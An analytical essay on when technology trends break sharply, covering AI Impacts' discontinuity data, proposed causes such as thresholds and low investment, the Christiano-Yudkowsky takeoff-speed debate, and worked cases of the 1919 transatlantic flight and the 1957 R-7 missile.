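# What Predicts When a Technology Trend Breaks Sharply

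## What counts as a sharp break, and the causes proposed for it

A technological discontinuity is a single advance that carries some measure of a technology far beyond its earlier trend. By 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT by weight. In 1945, the atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. These figures come from Katja Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (AI Impacts, 2015).

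Most technologies progress more smoothly. The ratings of the best chess programs and the capacity of transatlantic cables both rose for decades without such a break, and extending the recent trend would have predicted them fairly well. Forecasters rely on that regularity, so it helps them to know when it may fail. Grace (2015) argued in *The Biggest Technological Leaps* that the pace at which machines replace workers is a useful guide to what comes next if AI progress is gradual, but a much poorer one if it is abrupt.

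### Measuring a jump in years

Researchers usually call the quantity they are tracking a metric. To compare jumps in metrics as different as bridge spans and explosives, AI Impacts converts each one into years of earlier progress:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ previous yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. An advance counts as a discontinuity if it comes at least ten years early, and as a large one if at least a hundred years early.

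Because the measure subtracts the years elapsed, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once scores zero. The measure also doesn't cover a metric's first rise from zero. The number of scooters of a given brand goes from none to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases aside because every metric that starts at zero has a jump like this.

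The "previous yearly rate" depends on what shape the analyst thinks the earlier trend had. A metric that gains a fixed amount each year is linear. One that gains a fixed percentage is exponential, and its progress has to be counted in doublings instead of units. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives went from about half the effectiveness of TNT to about twice over roughly a thousand years, before the atomic bomb arrived at about 4,500 times. That is two doublings in a millennium and then eleven at once, which makes the bomb some 5,500 years early on an exponential trend (AI Impacts, with more exact data, settles on about 7,000) and about three million years early on a linear one. The bomb is a huge jump on either curve, but the size of the jump made by the steamship *Great Eastern* in 1858 depends much more on the curve chosen. Measured against exponential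 growth in the Royal Navy's largest warships, it came about 400 years early. Yet the growth of those warships was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that approaches infinite size at a finite date, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. An analyst can therefore find false jumps by fitting a curve that grows too slowly, or explain away almost any jump by fitting one that grows too fast.

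The choice of metric matters just as much. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was an enormous advance for short messages, but it was so slow that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. A technology's fame is also a poor guide to whether it broke a trend. Eli Whitney's cotton gin shows a discontinuity of 10 to 25 years, based on shaky data, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths when penicillin was introduced. One commenter on Nuño Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* took this as a reason to distrust the exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight and variables, somebody can always find a trend line on which an upheaval looks smooth. The commenter would rather ask whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to react to it, such as the Aztecs facing European ships. That is a fair question about consequences,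 but whether the technology itself left its trend is a separate question that only a stated metric can settle.

A jump in level also differs from a growth-rate change, which is a lasting shift in how fast a metric improves. James Tillman (2026) describes what looks like a current example, in which giving AI models more computation when they answer has probably sped up AI progress in general. Jumps and growth-rate changes often occur together. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the trends that AI Impacts studied changed rate fairly sharply at some point, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace warned that the count needed checking, but if it holds, a jump is often the first sign of a faster trend.

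### The AI Impacts investigation

Much of the historical evidence comes from one project, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its staff revised until March 2021. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to superconductors. They collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching for images of abrupt graphs, and offering bounties, which the magazine Discover put at $50 to $500 for a strong example. They then studied the suggestions that had usable data. Because they were looking for jumps rather than sampling trends at random, the frequency of jumps they found is at best a loose upper limit for technologies in general.

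In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers acknowledge how much they relied on judgement. They treated a trend as linear unless it curved upward, favoured exponential in doubtful cases, and considered other shapes only where the data clearly required them. After a burst of fast progress, they started a new trend at its third point, so that a single jump did not immediately raise their expectations of further progress. They also judged case by case whether a discontinuity was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation of it. Even a point a century ahead of the best-guess line can be unsurprising if the earlier points were few and scattered.

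They found 63 events that produced a discontinuity of some kind. Ten of these produced a large and robust one. In order of date, with AI Impacts' estimate of how early each came:

- Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC: tallest structure, more than 1,000 years
- SS *Great Eastern*, 1858: largest ship, about 400 years
- First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858: speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic, 2,085 years
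- Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866: the same metric, 1,335 years
- Paris Gun, a German long-range artillery piece, 1918: greatest altitude reached by a man-made object, 227 years
- First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919: speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic, 351 years
- George Washington Bridge, 1931: longest bridge span, about 130 years
- First nuclear weapons, 1945: explosive effect per unit of weight, about 7,000 years
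- First intercontinental ballistic missile, the Soviet R-7, 1957: speed of a military payload across the Atlantic, about 500 years
- The ceramic YBa2Cu3O7, 1987: highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance, 140 years

The accuracy of these exact-looking figures depends on the trend lines they are based on. Grace expected further checking to find many small errors and would not have been surprised if the list changed by an item or two, but would have been surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

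### Five conditions that might produce a jump

In 2015 Grace asked whether jumps usually follow a huge intellectual insight, the discovery of a new natural phenomenon, or a large upfront investment. Five conditions specific enough to test have emerged from that question and from the wider argument over whether AI progress will jump.

One proposed cause is a new physical mechanism, meaning a physical effect that nobody had used for the purpose before. Different effects work at different natural scales, sometimes with nothing in between, and Grace traces the leap in explosives mainly to the move from chemical to nuclear reactions. If this is a general cause, large jumps should cluster where the mechanism changes, and the gap between the old and new scales should roughly determine their size. Big jumps made with old physics would count against it, and so would changes of mechanism that leave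 the trend undisturbed. Computer hardware is a famous candidate for the second kind of counterexample. Korzekwa (2022) notes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that it kept to a remarkably smooth path through major changes in the underlying technology.

A jump may also come from a threshold, a minimum that a technology must reach on one dimension before it counts on another. For example, an aircraft has no transatlantic speed until it can fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic. A threshold produces a jump only if the new technology is improving faster than the established one and is kept out of the comparison until it is well ahead on the other dimension. The new technology's own performance should then improve smoothly, with the break appearing only on the broader metric. If its own performance also jumped, the threshold is at most part of the explanation.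 If new technologies usually reach the minimum while they are still level with the old one, thresholds will be common but will rarely cause jumps.

One proposed explanation for sharp jumps is that few people had been trying to improve the metric. AI Impacts' deliberately silly example is the number of eight-foot unicorns made of marshmallow, which could rise sharply as soon as one rich person took an interest. A more serious version distinguishes features, which are good to have but are not the main purpose of an activity (the size of a ship), from performance proxies, which come close to that purpose (cotton cleaned per worker per day). Jumps should then be more common in features, while a contested metric, one that many capable groups are trying directly to improve, should move in smaller steps. Frequent large jumps in contested metrics would refute this explanation. In 2020 Grace still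 listed it as a question the data might answer.

Low prior investment means that little money and labour went into improving a metric before the advance, whatever people were aiming at. It differs from neglect of the metric as a goal. Shipbuilders spent heavily for centuries without making size their goal, and a metric that everyone wants to improve may attract almost no money because nobody sees a way to start. If low investment helps cause sharp breaks, the first serious work on a poorly funded problem should often produce a big step. Big steps after decades of heavy spending would be evidence against this explanation, as would slow progress on poorly funded problems once the money comes.

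Another proposed cause is a small number of competitors. When many groups pursue the same goal, one of them will probably get a slightly worse version working shortly before the best version appears, which makes the final step smaller. With only one or two groups, there may be no intermediate version. Having few competitors differs from low investment because a single organisation can spend enormous sums. If this explanation is right, fields with few capable groups should show larger steps and a wider gap between the leader and the runner-up. Jumps in crowded fields would be evidence against it, as would monopolists who advance in small, regular steps.

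The last three tend to occur together, since a metric that nobody much wants to improve will also have little funding and few people working on it. A single historical case is therefore rarely enough to distinguish them.

### Low effort and rising effort

People discussing investment often conflate two claims. One is that low past effort leaves easy gains undiscovered, so whoever first looks properly will find them. The other is that a sudden rise in effort causes a jump by compressing many years of work into a few.

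A rise in effort can cause a discontinuity even without easy gains. In the worked example above, the metric was rising by 2 units a year. If spending is twenty times higher for five years, and each unit of money buys as much progress as before, the metric gains 40 units a year and reaches 800. If the result comes out all at once, it counts as a 95-year discontinuity, although the technology has become no easier to improve. If easy gains are the cause, a small team with a modest budget should be able to make a jump. When spending goes from almost nothing to a very large sum, both explanations predict a jump, and an analyst can separate them only by estimating how much progress each unit of money bought.

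Commenters on Sempere's post discussed this distinction in relation to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. One argued that when a developer spends more and gets better results along a predicted curve, any jump comes from the spending and should not count as technological. Another replied that, as far as they could recall, several of AI Impacts' own discontinuities had come from jumps in resources. Korzekwa similarly says that many records for ship size and building height seem to have happened mainly because somebody had the means and the desire to build something very big with existing materials and methods.

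### Explaining a jump and predicting one

After a sharp break, it is easy to name a condition that was present as the cause, even when the dates don't support it. For example, the critical mass of material that a nuclear weapon needs can account for only a tiny part of the jump in explosive strength, though it might seem to explain why weak nuclear weapons didn't come before powerful ones. Grace tested this explanation against the dates. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation, and nobody knew before then that concentrating fissile uranium mattered. Even if nuclear weapons had grown stronger gradually over those seven years, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of ordinary progress every year.

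To predict a sharp break, a condition must also be visible before the jump and less common among trends that stayed smooth. Grace argues that anyone watching rocket speeds in the 1950s could have foreseen the leap in weapon delivery. The jump in the superconductor record was harder to foresee, because physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (roughly −243°C), and the 1987 material was superconducting above 90 kelvin.

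Several kinds of evidence bear on the five conditions. Economic theory gives reasons to expect competition to smooth progress, and the assumptions under which it would not, but does not show how often sharp breaks occur. Historical cases are good for checking whether a supposed cause was at work and when people could have noticed it, but a collection of only jumps cannot show how often the same cause was present without a jump. That requires comparing many trends, preferably chosen without regard to whether they jumped. Sempere tried this with fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list, but relied on personal judgement instead of measured data.

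Market and algorithm data allow finer measurement of how step size varies with the number of competitors, though most of those steps are far smaller than any on the list of ten. Programming contests hold the task and scoring fixed while many people work on it. In a field experiment, the researcher can set the incentives or the number of rivals, which gives the best evidence of cause and effect. Both usually run for weeks, not decades. AI results from the past few years come with dense records and, in some cases, forecasts written beforehand, but many of the metrics are so new that there is hardly an earlier trend to break.

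## Why competition might smooth progress, and when it would not

The claim that contested metrics improve smoothly has a theoretical argument behind it, and the best-known version comes from a debate about AI. Some people expect machines to go from unimpressive to overwhelmingly capable within days or weeks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this unlikely. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, starts from the observation that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to work out than the thing itself. Little in his reasoning is specific to AI. It has three premises:

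- A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to make.
- The slightly worse version is nearly as valuable.
- Many people want the result and are trying to get it.

If all of these conditions hold, somebody will make the worse version before anybody makes the better one. Somebody will also have made a slightly worse version before that, and so on, so the best version is always only a small step beyond what already exists.

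Profit drives people to fill in the intermediate steps. Christiano argued that if somebody can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody else could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that merely transformed it. He later debated this argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a chat conversation published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

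In a further exchange with Yudkowsky in November 2021, Christiano reduced his view to two expectations. First, when many people are making slow, steady progress on something, a giant jump is surprising, and such jumps shouldn't account for most of the progress. Second, when something is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it. He meant both as claims about what is typical and allowed for exceptions. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

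### When nobody makes the worse version

A group with no rivals may have no reason to stop and show an inferior version. Christiano accepts this. He told Yudkowsky that it is easier to improve things people have spent little on, and he attributed the sudden rise of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to a switch from individual programmers to a large laboratory.

Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but nothing like our technology. If evolution could produce such a leap with so small a change, perhaps engineers could too. Christiano's reply is similar to his previous one. He says that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, and that features of human technology that nobody is optimising also change rapidly all the time. Yudkowsky objects that a modest number of genetic changes turned an animal suited to chimpanzee life into one that could master nuclear physics. He concludes that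 some designs must improve greatly with a small addition, and that engineers might come across one whatever they were aiming at.

The argument also fails where a slightly worse version is worth nothing. Yudkowsky noted that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. He also asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that preceded Bitcoin by a year, had all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. These are good examples against the view that similar designs bring similar results. Christiano, however, claims that earlier systems could already do practically the same thing, and said he had no strong view about whether they would contain 90% of the technology. An observer can check his claim against a performance metric, but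 it also means that a technology with a long line of similar-looking ancestors may still jump.

Even when the worse version is valuable, it may not come early enough to matter. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano takes "before" to mean five years before, when it might mean five days. He has a point about trends. If a technology is about to leap a thousand years ahead of its trend, and a version half as far ahead appears a week earlier, the trend has two jumps of about 500 years each and is just as broken. The argument works only if the worse versions are spread over roughly the time the old trend would have taken.

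Competition can also fail to smooth visible progress when laboratories keep their work secret. A laboratory may go through every intermediate version and publish only the last. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, Yudkowsky compared it with the best coding assistant previously on the market and deliberately left out OpenAI's earlier internal prototypes. Christiano expected the usefulness of such systems to rise smoothly, with the size of the visible steps depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release something. One reader of Alexander's summary was willing to believe that AlphaGo's rating had looked continuous to people inside DeepMind's London office, but thought this showed how little the theory of smooth progress rules out, since a straight line will always fit for some group over some period.

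Secrecy alone doesn't produce a discontinuity, because the jump is measured against where the public trend would have been by the time the work was revealed. The hidden work must also have gone faster than that trend, for example because the group was spending far more than outsiders realised.

### Secrets in crowded fields

Yudkowsky's main reply to Christiano is that many people can work in a field without any of them working on the thing that matters. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, which is something that people could know but few do. He says Christiano's argument requires a field with no secrets, where everybody with money knows which paths will be profitable and is already investing in them. In a world like that, factories for mRNA vaccines would have been ready when COVID-19 appeared, because somebody would have calculated the profit in advance.

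Large total spending doesn't rule out secrets of this kind, since the money may be going elsewhere. The Wrights' budget was a tiny part of what the world was spending on ways to travel. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about fifteen people with similar corporate backing was trying to build a system like it. Advances often come where, in Yudkowsky's words, "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". He suggests that a secret, measured in spending, would mean somebody spends $1 billion on the path that turns out to matter before anybody else has spent $100 million on it.

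He grants that some industries resemble Christiano's picture. In chip-making, companies invest heavily in many tiny innovations that add up, and it is hard to make a chip with 50% better transistors before TSMC, the leading manufacturer, does. But he considers such industries a special case, and points out that even in chip-making, TSMC has an advantage its competitors don't share.

Christiano answers that secrets get smaller as the stakes rise, because an unproven approach attracts more speculative money the more it might be worth. An approach that could transform the world should therefore not stay neglected until it succeeds. Yudkowsky asked whether this view depended on world-changing AI coming from mainstream research rather than from an obscure area. Christiano agreed that something like this was "a load-bearing assumption". He also said that big applications of AI that came from clever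 insights in uncrowded areas would seriously challenge his view.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed their disagreement using the example of EfficientZero, a 2021 system that learned to play Atari games from perhaps a quarter as much practice as the earlier system it built on. Yudkowsky thought this might refute Christiano's view. Christiano replied that few people had been trying to improve this measure, and that his rough guess was that it had improved twofold the year before and fourfold the year before that. He said a fourfold jump becomes steadily less likely, but never impossible, as earlier progress gets slower and more people try to improve the metric. This claim is more believable than saying jumps never happen, but it is also harder to refute. Yudkowsky protested that whenever he proposed a test, he was told that present conditions differed too much from the future conditions Christiano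 had in mind.

### Where one field ends and another begins

A commenter on the November exchange raised a more general problem. The prediction depends on where one draws the edge of a "field", and if a defender of Christiano can redraw it to excuse every jump, the theory predicts nothing. If a startup beats large companies, the defender can say the field was uncrowded because only the startup was working on its particular problem, even though many others were working on software. The Wright brothers' field was arguably uncrowded if it was heavier-than-air flight, but somewhat crowded if it included balloons and airships. And if a small group one day makes a huge leap in AI using some unforeseen "Technology X", the defender can say that hardly anyone had been working on Technology X.

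Christiano answered by defining the field by its goal. He wrote that he would be surprised to see an uncrowded technology rapidly overtake the best existing way of doing something people care a lot about, even if the goal was as broad as making money. He thought this happens but accounts for a minority of progress. A new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field nobody pays attention until it wins, whereas in a large field people invest heavily well before it catches up. Solar power, digital computers and early automobiles seemed to him to fit this pattern. When investment starts early, an observer can draw a smooth curve for each approach and estimate when they will cross.

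Defining a field by its goal removes most of the freedom to redraw its boundaries, provided that the analyst names the goal and counts the competitors before the result is known. It also makes the claim that competition smooths progress much easier to refute. Shipping lines had long competed over the speed of Atlantic crossings, so by this standard the first non-stop flight in 1919 was a large jump in a field with many competitors. Christiano's defenders would have to explain the jump by arguing that an aircraft that gets only halfway is useless.

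Another commenter didn't think the dependence on boundaries was a problem. They expected progress to be jumpy in a narrow field and smooth in a broad one, because the jumps in a broad field's many parts average out. The objector liked this, but asked how to weight the parts. The Manhattan Project may have been a small jump when averaged over every branch of military technology, yet its consequences were enormous.

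One proposed test of Christiano's model is to measure the returns on all startups, including the failures. If startups returned 100% while the rest of the economy returned 5%, investors would be missing a large opportunity and the model would be wrong. If startups returned 10%, that would look like an ordinary reward for risk. The objector replied that expected progress can rise smoothly while actual progress jumps. That seems right, because competition between investors can use up the opportunities that everyone can see, but it can't make a risky project succeed gradually.

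A commenter in the same discussion proposed a simple model with two parameters: how lumpy the available discoveries are and how much total effort goes into finding them. The commenter expected more people to make progress smoother, other things being equal, partly because even a brilliant insight leaves many fiddly real-world details to work out. But if the discoveries are lumpy enough, progress could still jump even with tens of trillions of dollars invested in the field.

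The objector asked why having more people in a field should make progress more continuous, and not just faster. Perhaps the causation is reversed, and fields that offer many small, profitable improvements attract a lot of people. Researchers would then find smooth progress in crowded fields even if crowding did nothing to smooth it.

### The best of many attempts

The mathematics of records gives a way to check whether numbers alone can do the smoothing. Suppose that each attempt at a better technology is an independent random draw, and that the state of the art is the best draw so far. Christiano's slightly worse version is then the second-best draw. The gap between the two depends on the number of attempts and on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly results become rarer as they get better. The expected gaps are:

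| Number of attempts | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 28 |

The uniform distribution has a maximum value, so as attempts accumulate, the best of them cluster just below it. With n attempts, the expected gap between the best two is 1/(n + 1). Christiano's conclusion holds in this case, and a crowded field will nearly always contain a close second.

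With an exponential tail, quality has no ceiling, but each extra unit reduces the odds of a draw reaching it by the same factor. The best draw therefore beats the second best by the same amount on average, however high the second best is. This expected gap stays at 1 whether ten people or ten million have tried.

A Pareto tail is heavier still. With an exponent of 2, the chance of exceeding a value x is 1/x², so doubling x only cuts that chance to a quarter. The expected gap between the best and second-best results is close to 0.89√n, which grows with the number of competitors. But the expected best result is always twice the expected second best, so an analyst who measures progress in doublings would see a roughly constant lead here too.

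The timing of records can be worked out just as simply. After N attempts, the chance that the latest is the best so far is 1/N, because each of them is equally likely to be the best. If the total number of attempts is growing at a rate g per year, there are gN new ones each year, and:

records per year = gN × (1/N) = g

If the total number of attempts in a field grows 5% a year, the field will set a record about once every twenty years, whether it has made a thousand attempts or a million. This holds for any continuous distribution of results. If the distribution also has an exponential tail, each record beats the last by the same amount on average, so the metric rises by g average steps a year, where g is the growth rate. An average step is therefore worth 1/g years of progress, or twenty years at 5% growth.

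A step worth twenty years of progress is on trend if it follows a twenty-year wait. But step sizes and waits both vary at random, so a big step sometimes follows a short wait and produces a discontinuity. Measured against the long-run average growth rate g, the share of records that arrive at least D years early is ½e^(−gD). At 5% growth, about 30% of records come at least ten years early, and about one in 300 comes at least a hundred years early. At 30% growth, about 2.5% come at least ten years early, and hundred-year jumps practically never happen.

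In this model, a trend is smoother when the total number of attempts grows faster, regardless of how many people work in the field. A huge field whose workforce has been constant for fifty years adds only about 2% a year to its total, so its steps, measured in years of progress, will be larger than those of a tiny field that is expanding quickly. However, a sudden burst of work that doubles the number of attempts ever made raises the expected record by ln 2, or about 0.7 of an average step, which is fourteen years of progress at the 5% rate. A burst that multiplies the total by ten adds about 46 years of progress.

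Nobody knows in general which tail real technologies have, and a field near a physical limit may well resemble the uniform case. But the objector was right to ask, because adding people can move a field further ahead without making its steps smaller.

### What else can smooth progress

Engineers usually start from the best design they know about rather than making independent draws. If designs are published, that is the best design anyone has. Suppose engineers make twenty attempts a year to improve on it, and one in ten succeeds. The metric then improves twice a year, and each improvement is worth six months of progress. With 200 attempts a year and the same success rate, it improves twenty times a year, and each improvement is worth about eighteen days.

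Crowding does smooth progress in this case, because everyone can build on everyone else's partial results. The benefit lasts only while improvements stay about as easy to find. If the success rate falls in proportion to the work already done, the number of people cancels out again, as it did with independent draws. If people keep their partial results to themselves, they are again making separate attempts. Programming contests in which entrants can see one another's partial results show more directly how much sharing matters.

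Publication also supports Christiano's argument about investment. To invest in a promising approach before it overtakes the old one, outsiders need to know that it exists and how fast it is improving.

A metric can also be smooth because it combines many separate parts. If it is the average of a hundred components that each set records independently, its steps come a hundred times as often and are each a hundredth of the size. At 5% growth, an average step is then worth about ten weeks of progress instead of twenty years, even though the individual discoveries are just as lumpy. This may explain the smoothness of some broad measures better than competition does, though a crowded industry will often have both.

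Averaging smooths progress much less if the gains have a heavy tail, because one enormous success can outweigh all the others combined. The objector made this point about the impact of inventions and expected even the right average to remain fairly jumpy. Averaging also smooths progress less if the components depend on one another.

### Components that have to change together

McNerney, Farmer, Redner and Trancik (2011) studied that dependence with a mathematical model in *Role of design complexity in technology improvement*. They treat a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost, and a map of which components affect which others. In each attempt at innovation, the designer picks a component at random, draws new random costs for it and every component it affects, and keeps the new design only if the total cost of those components falls.

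If every cluster contains d components, the cost of the whole technology in the long run follows a power law:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. Links between components slow progress because the new costs across a whole cluster have to be low at the same time. When γ = 1, halving the cost takes twice as many total attempts if the components are independent (d = 1), and eight times as many if they have to change in groups of three (d = 3).

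In most real designs, the clusters differ in size, and designers may be able to change a component through more than one cluster. The smallest of these clusters determines how fast the component improves in the long run. Components whose smallest cluster is still large become bottlenecks and eventually limit the whole technology.

Progress is smoother when a technology has many bottlenecks, because their separate improvements average out and the cost falls steadily. If there are only one or two, the total cost can stay almost level for a long time, because improvements elsewhere hardly affect it, and then drop suddenly when someone finds a better version of the limiting part.

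In this model, competitors matter only because they make more attempts. More competitors will get through the level periods sooner, but they will meet the same sequence of long waits and sudden gains. Engineers can often map the links between components beforehand, so bottlenecks are easier to forecast from than the tail of a distribution, which is hard to judge until the rare results arrive. A design in which one expensive part can't change without many others is a warning sign of uneven progress, though not necessarily of a discontinuity.

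## Jumps that came when a technology passed a minimum requirement

A technology that must pass a threshold before it enters the record, such as an aircraft that lacks the range to cross the Atlantic, can keep improving in the meantime. The size of the jump when it enters depends on how fast it and the established technology are improving, and on how long it was excluded.

### Two curves and a minimum range

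Imagine an established technology, the incumbent, whose speed rises by b knots a year, and a challenger whose speed rises by c knots a year, where c is larger. If nothing keeps the challenger out, it takes the record on the day it draws level. The record rises faster from then on, but it doesn't jump. Land speed records come close to this pattern. AI Impacts reports that they went from gaining 1.8 mph a year to gaining 164 mph a year soon after the first jet-propelled vehicle, with no discontinuity of more than ten years against a single linear trend. (Splitting the records into several shorter trends does produce four, the largest of 25 years.)

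Now add a minimum range, and suppose the challenger reaches it only some years after overtaking the incumbent in speed. At the moment of entry:

jump in years = (challenger's speed − incumbent's speed) ÷ incumbent's yearly gain

This is the same measure of discontinuity as before. The years elapsed drop out because the incumbent's speed here is what its trend implies on the day of entry, not its last recorded value. The challenger's lead grows by c − b knots for every year it has to wait, so if it drew level w years before entry:

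jump in years = (c/b − 1) × w

A challenger that improves twice as fast as the incumbent would need a century to make a large jump, compared with five years for one that improves 21 times as fast. A minimum requirement therefore adds little to the size of a jump unless the incumbent improves slowly and the challenger quickly.

### The Atlantic flight of 1919

Ships, the incumbent technology, gained speed slowly. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial honour for the liner with the fastest crossing in regular service, and between 1841 and 1909 the record rose from about 11 knots to 26, or 0.22 knots a year. AI Impacts found only one discontinuity in those decades, in 1884, when the steamship *Oregon* raised the record by the equivalent of ten years of progress at the previous rate.

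In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber, the Vickers Vimy, from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots. Ship speeds had been rising by 0.22 knots per year, a trend that implied about 28 knots by then, so the flight came (106 − 28) ÷ 0.22, or roughly 350 years, early. The exact figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* is 351 years. It applies to both passenger speed and payload speed because, until the late 1950s, a weapon could cross the ocean only as fast as a crewed vehicle.

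By 1919 powered aeroplanes had existed for more than fifteen years. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of 30 mph, or 26 knots, which the best liners averaged in 1909. Grace calculates that if the Flyer could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. Even that overstates the lead, because it compares the Flyer's top speed with the liners' average speed. Between the Flyer and Alcock and Brown's 1919 crossing at 106 knots, aeroplane speeds rose by about 5 knots a year, some 23 times the rate for ships. Each year that aeroplanes lacked the range to cross the Atlantic therefore added about 22 years to the eventual jump.

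The delay before aeroplanes had enough range explains almost all of the 351-year jump. AI Impacts took the flight as support for the idea that jumps come from fundamental changes in technology, but the aeroplane was newer still in 1903, when even one with enough range would have hardly changed the record. Aeroplane speed also rose fairly smoothly, as the threshold explanation requires. In airspeed records from 1903 to 1976, AI Impacts found only one discontinuity, of 19 years, in 1956.

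Aviation records give an idea of what an observer could have seen coming:

| Date | Aeroplane speed record (mph) | Aeroplane distance record (miles) | Ship trend (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1905 | 38 | 24 | 29 |
| December 1909 | 48 | 146 | 30 |
| September 1912 | 108 | 628 | 31 |
| June 1914 | 135 | 1,181 | 31 |
| June 1919 | 163 | 1,884 | 32 |

Pilots set the speed records over short courses, so those figures overstate what an aeroplane could have averaged across an ocean. Long flights are a better guide. In February 1914 Karl Ingold flew for 16 hours and 20 minutes, slightly longer than Alcock and Brown's later Atlantic crossing, and covered 1,056 miles at about 56 knots. A crossing at that speed in 1914 would have been some 130 years ahead of the trend for ships.

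The date was harder to estimate, but a rough forecast was possible. The distance record had grown by about 225 miles a year since the end of 1909, and the shortest crossing is about 1,600 miles. A straight line through those records reaches that distance in the spring of 1916, and an exponential curve reaches it in early 1915. In April 1913 the *Daily Mail*, a London newspaper, had offered £10,000 for a crossing. Its rules allowed 72 hours, slower than a liner's pace, so the prize rewarded range and reliability much more than speed. The aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss and the naval officer John Cyril Porte had a flying boat ready for an attempt in the summer of 1914, but war broke out and the newspaper suspended the contest. Nobody can know whether the attempt would have succeeded, but a forecaster working from these records in 1914 would have correctly expected a large jump within a few years.

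By 1919 the non-stop crossing had plenty of competitors, and four teams took aircraft to Newfoundland to attempt it. Harry Hawker and Kenneth Mackenzie-Grieve came down in the sea with engine failure, Frederick Raynham and C. W. F. Morgan crashed on take-off under the weight of their fuel, and the Handley Page team was still testing when Alcock and Brown left. Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions fails here because an aeroplane that almost crossed the Atlantic added nothing to the record. More competitors could have made the jump smaller only by producing an earlier crossing. Each year of waiting added 22 years to its size, so halving the jump would have required a crossing by about 1911.

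Some inferior ways of flying across the Atlantic worked but did not break the speed record. In May 1919 the US Navy's flying boat NC-4 flew from Newfoundland to Lisbon by way of the Azores. It spent only 27 hours in the air, but the trip took almost eleven days. The British airship R34 crossed that July in about four and a half days. The liner *Mauretania* had taken the same time in 1907, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833*.

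### The missile of 1957

A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can go far only if it starts fast. This makes range and speed nearly the same problem for missiles, though they were partly separate problems for aeroplanes.

The minimum speed follows from school physics, ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth. A launch at 45 degrees gives the longest range for a given launch speed v. The missile then climbs at v/√2, so gravity (g) brings it back down after √2 × v/g seconds. It also moves forward at v/√2 the whole time. Multiplying the two gives:

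range = v²/g, so v = √(g × range)

The shortest Atlantic crossing is about 2,575 km. To cover that distance, a rocket needs a launch speed of √(9.81 × 2,575,000), or about 5,000 metres a second. Its horizontal speed is then about 3,550 metres a second, or 6,900 knots, which Grace rounds to 7,000. A steeper launch would make the crossing slower but require an even faster rocket.

The previous record in the payload series was 288 knots, set by a Lockheed Constellation airliner in 1945, and aircraft had been gaining about 18 knots a year. A missile barely fast enough to cross the Atlantic in 1957 would have been about 350 years ahead of that trend. AI Impacts estimates that the Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, travelled at about 10,000 knots, which put it about 500 years ahead. That speed is uncertain, but the jump would be under a century only if the R-7 had travelled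 forward at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 km. The series has no entry between 1945 and 1957, although jet bombers were already in service by then. Adding a 500-knot bomber in 1955 would still leave a jump of about 460 years.

So a ballistic missile could have entered the record without a jump only if aircraft had first reached nearly 7,000 knots. This was possible in principle, and Grace notes that there would have been no discontinuity if rocket speeds had grown no faster than aircraft speeds. The width of the ocean also mattered, because a missile crossing a 50 km strait needs a forward speed of less than 1,000 knots, which wartime rockets could already exceed.

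An observer could have calculated the minimum size of this jump in Atlantic crossing speed more than a decade ahead. In 1944 a German V-2 rocket reached an altitude of about 175 km. A rocket fired at 45 degrees travels about twice as far as it climbs when fired straight up, so the V-2 could travel roughly 350 km. Crossing the Atlantic takes a bit more than seven times that range, and because range grows with the square of speed, a rocket would need to be about 2.7 times as fast. It would cross at about 7,000 knots, and aircraft were nowhere near that speed, so any rocket able to make the crossing would break the record by a wide margin.

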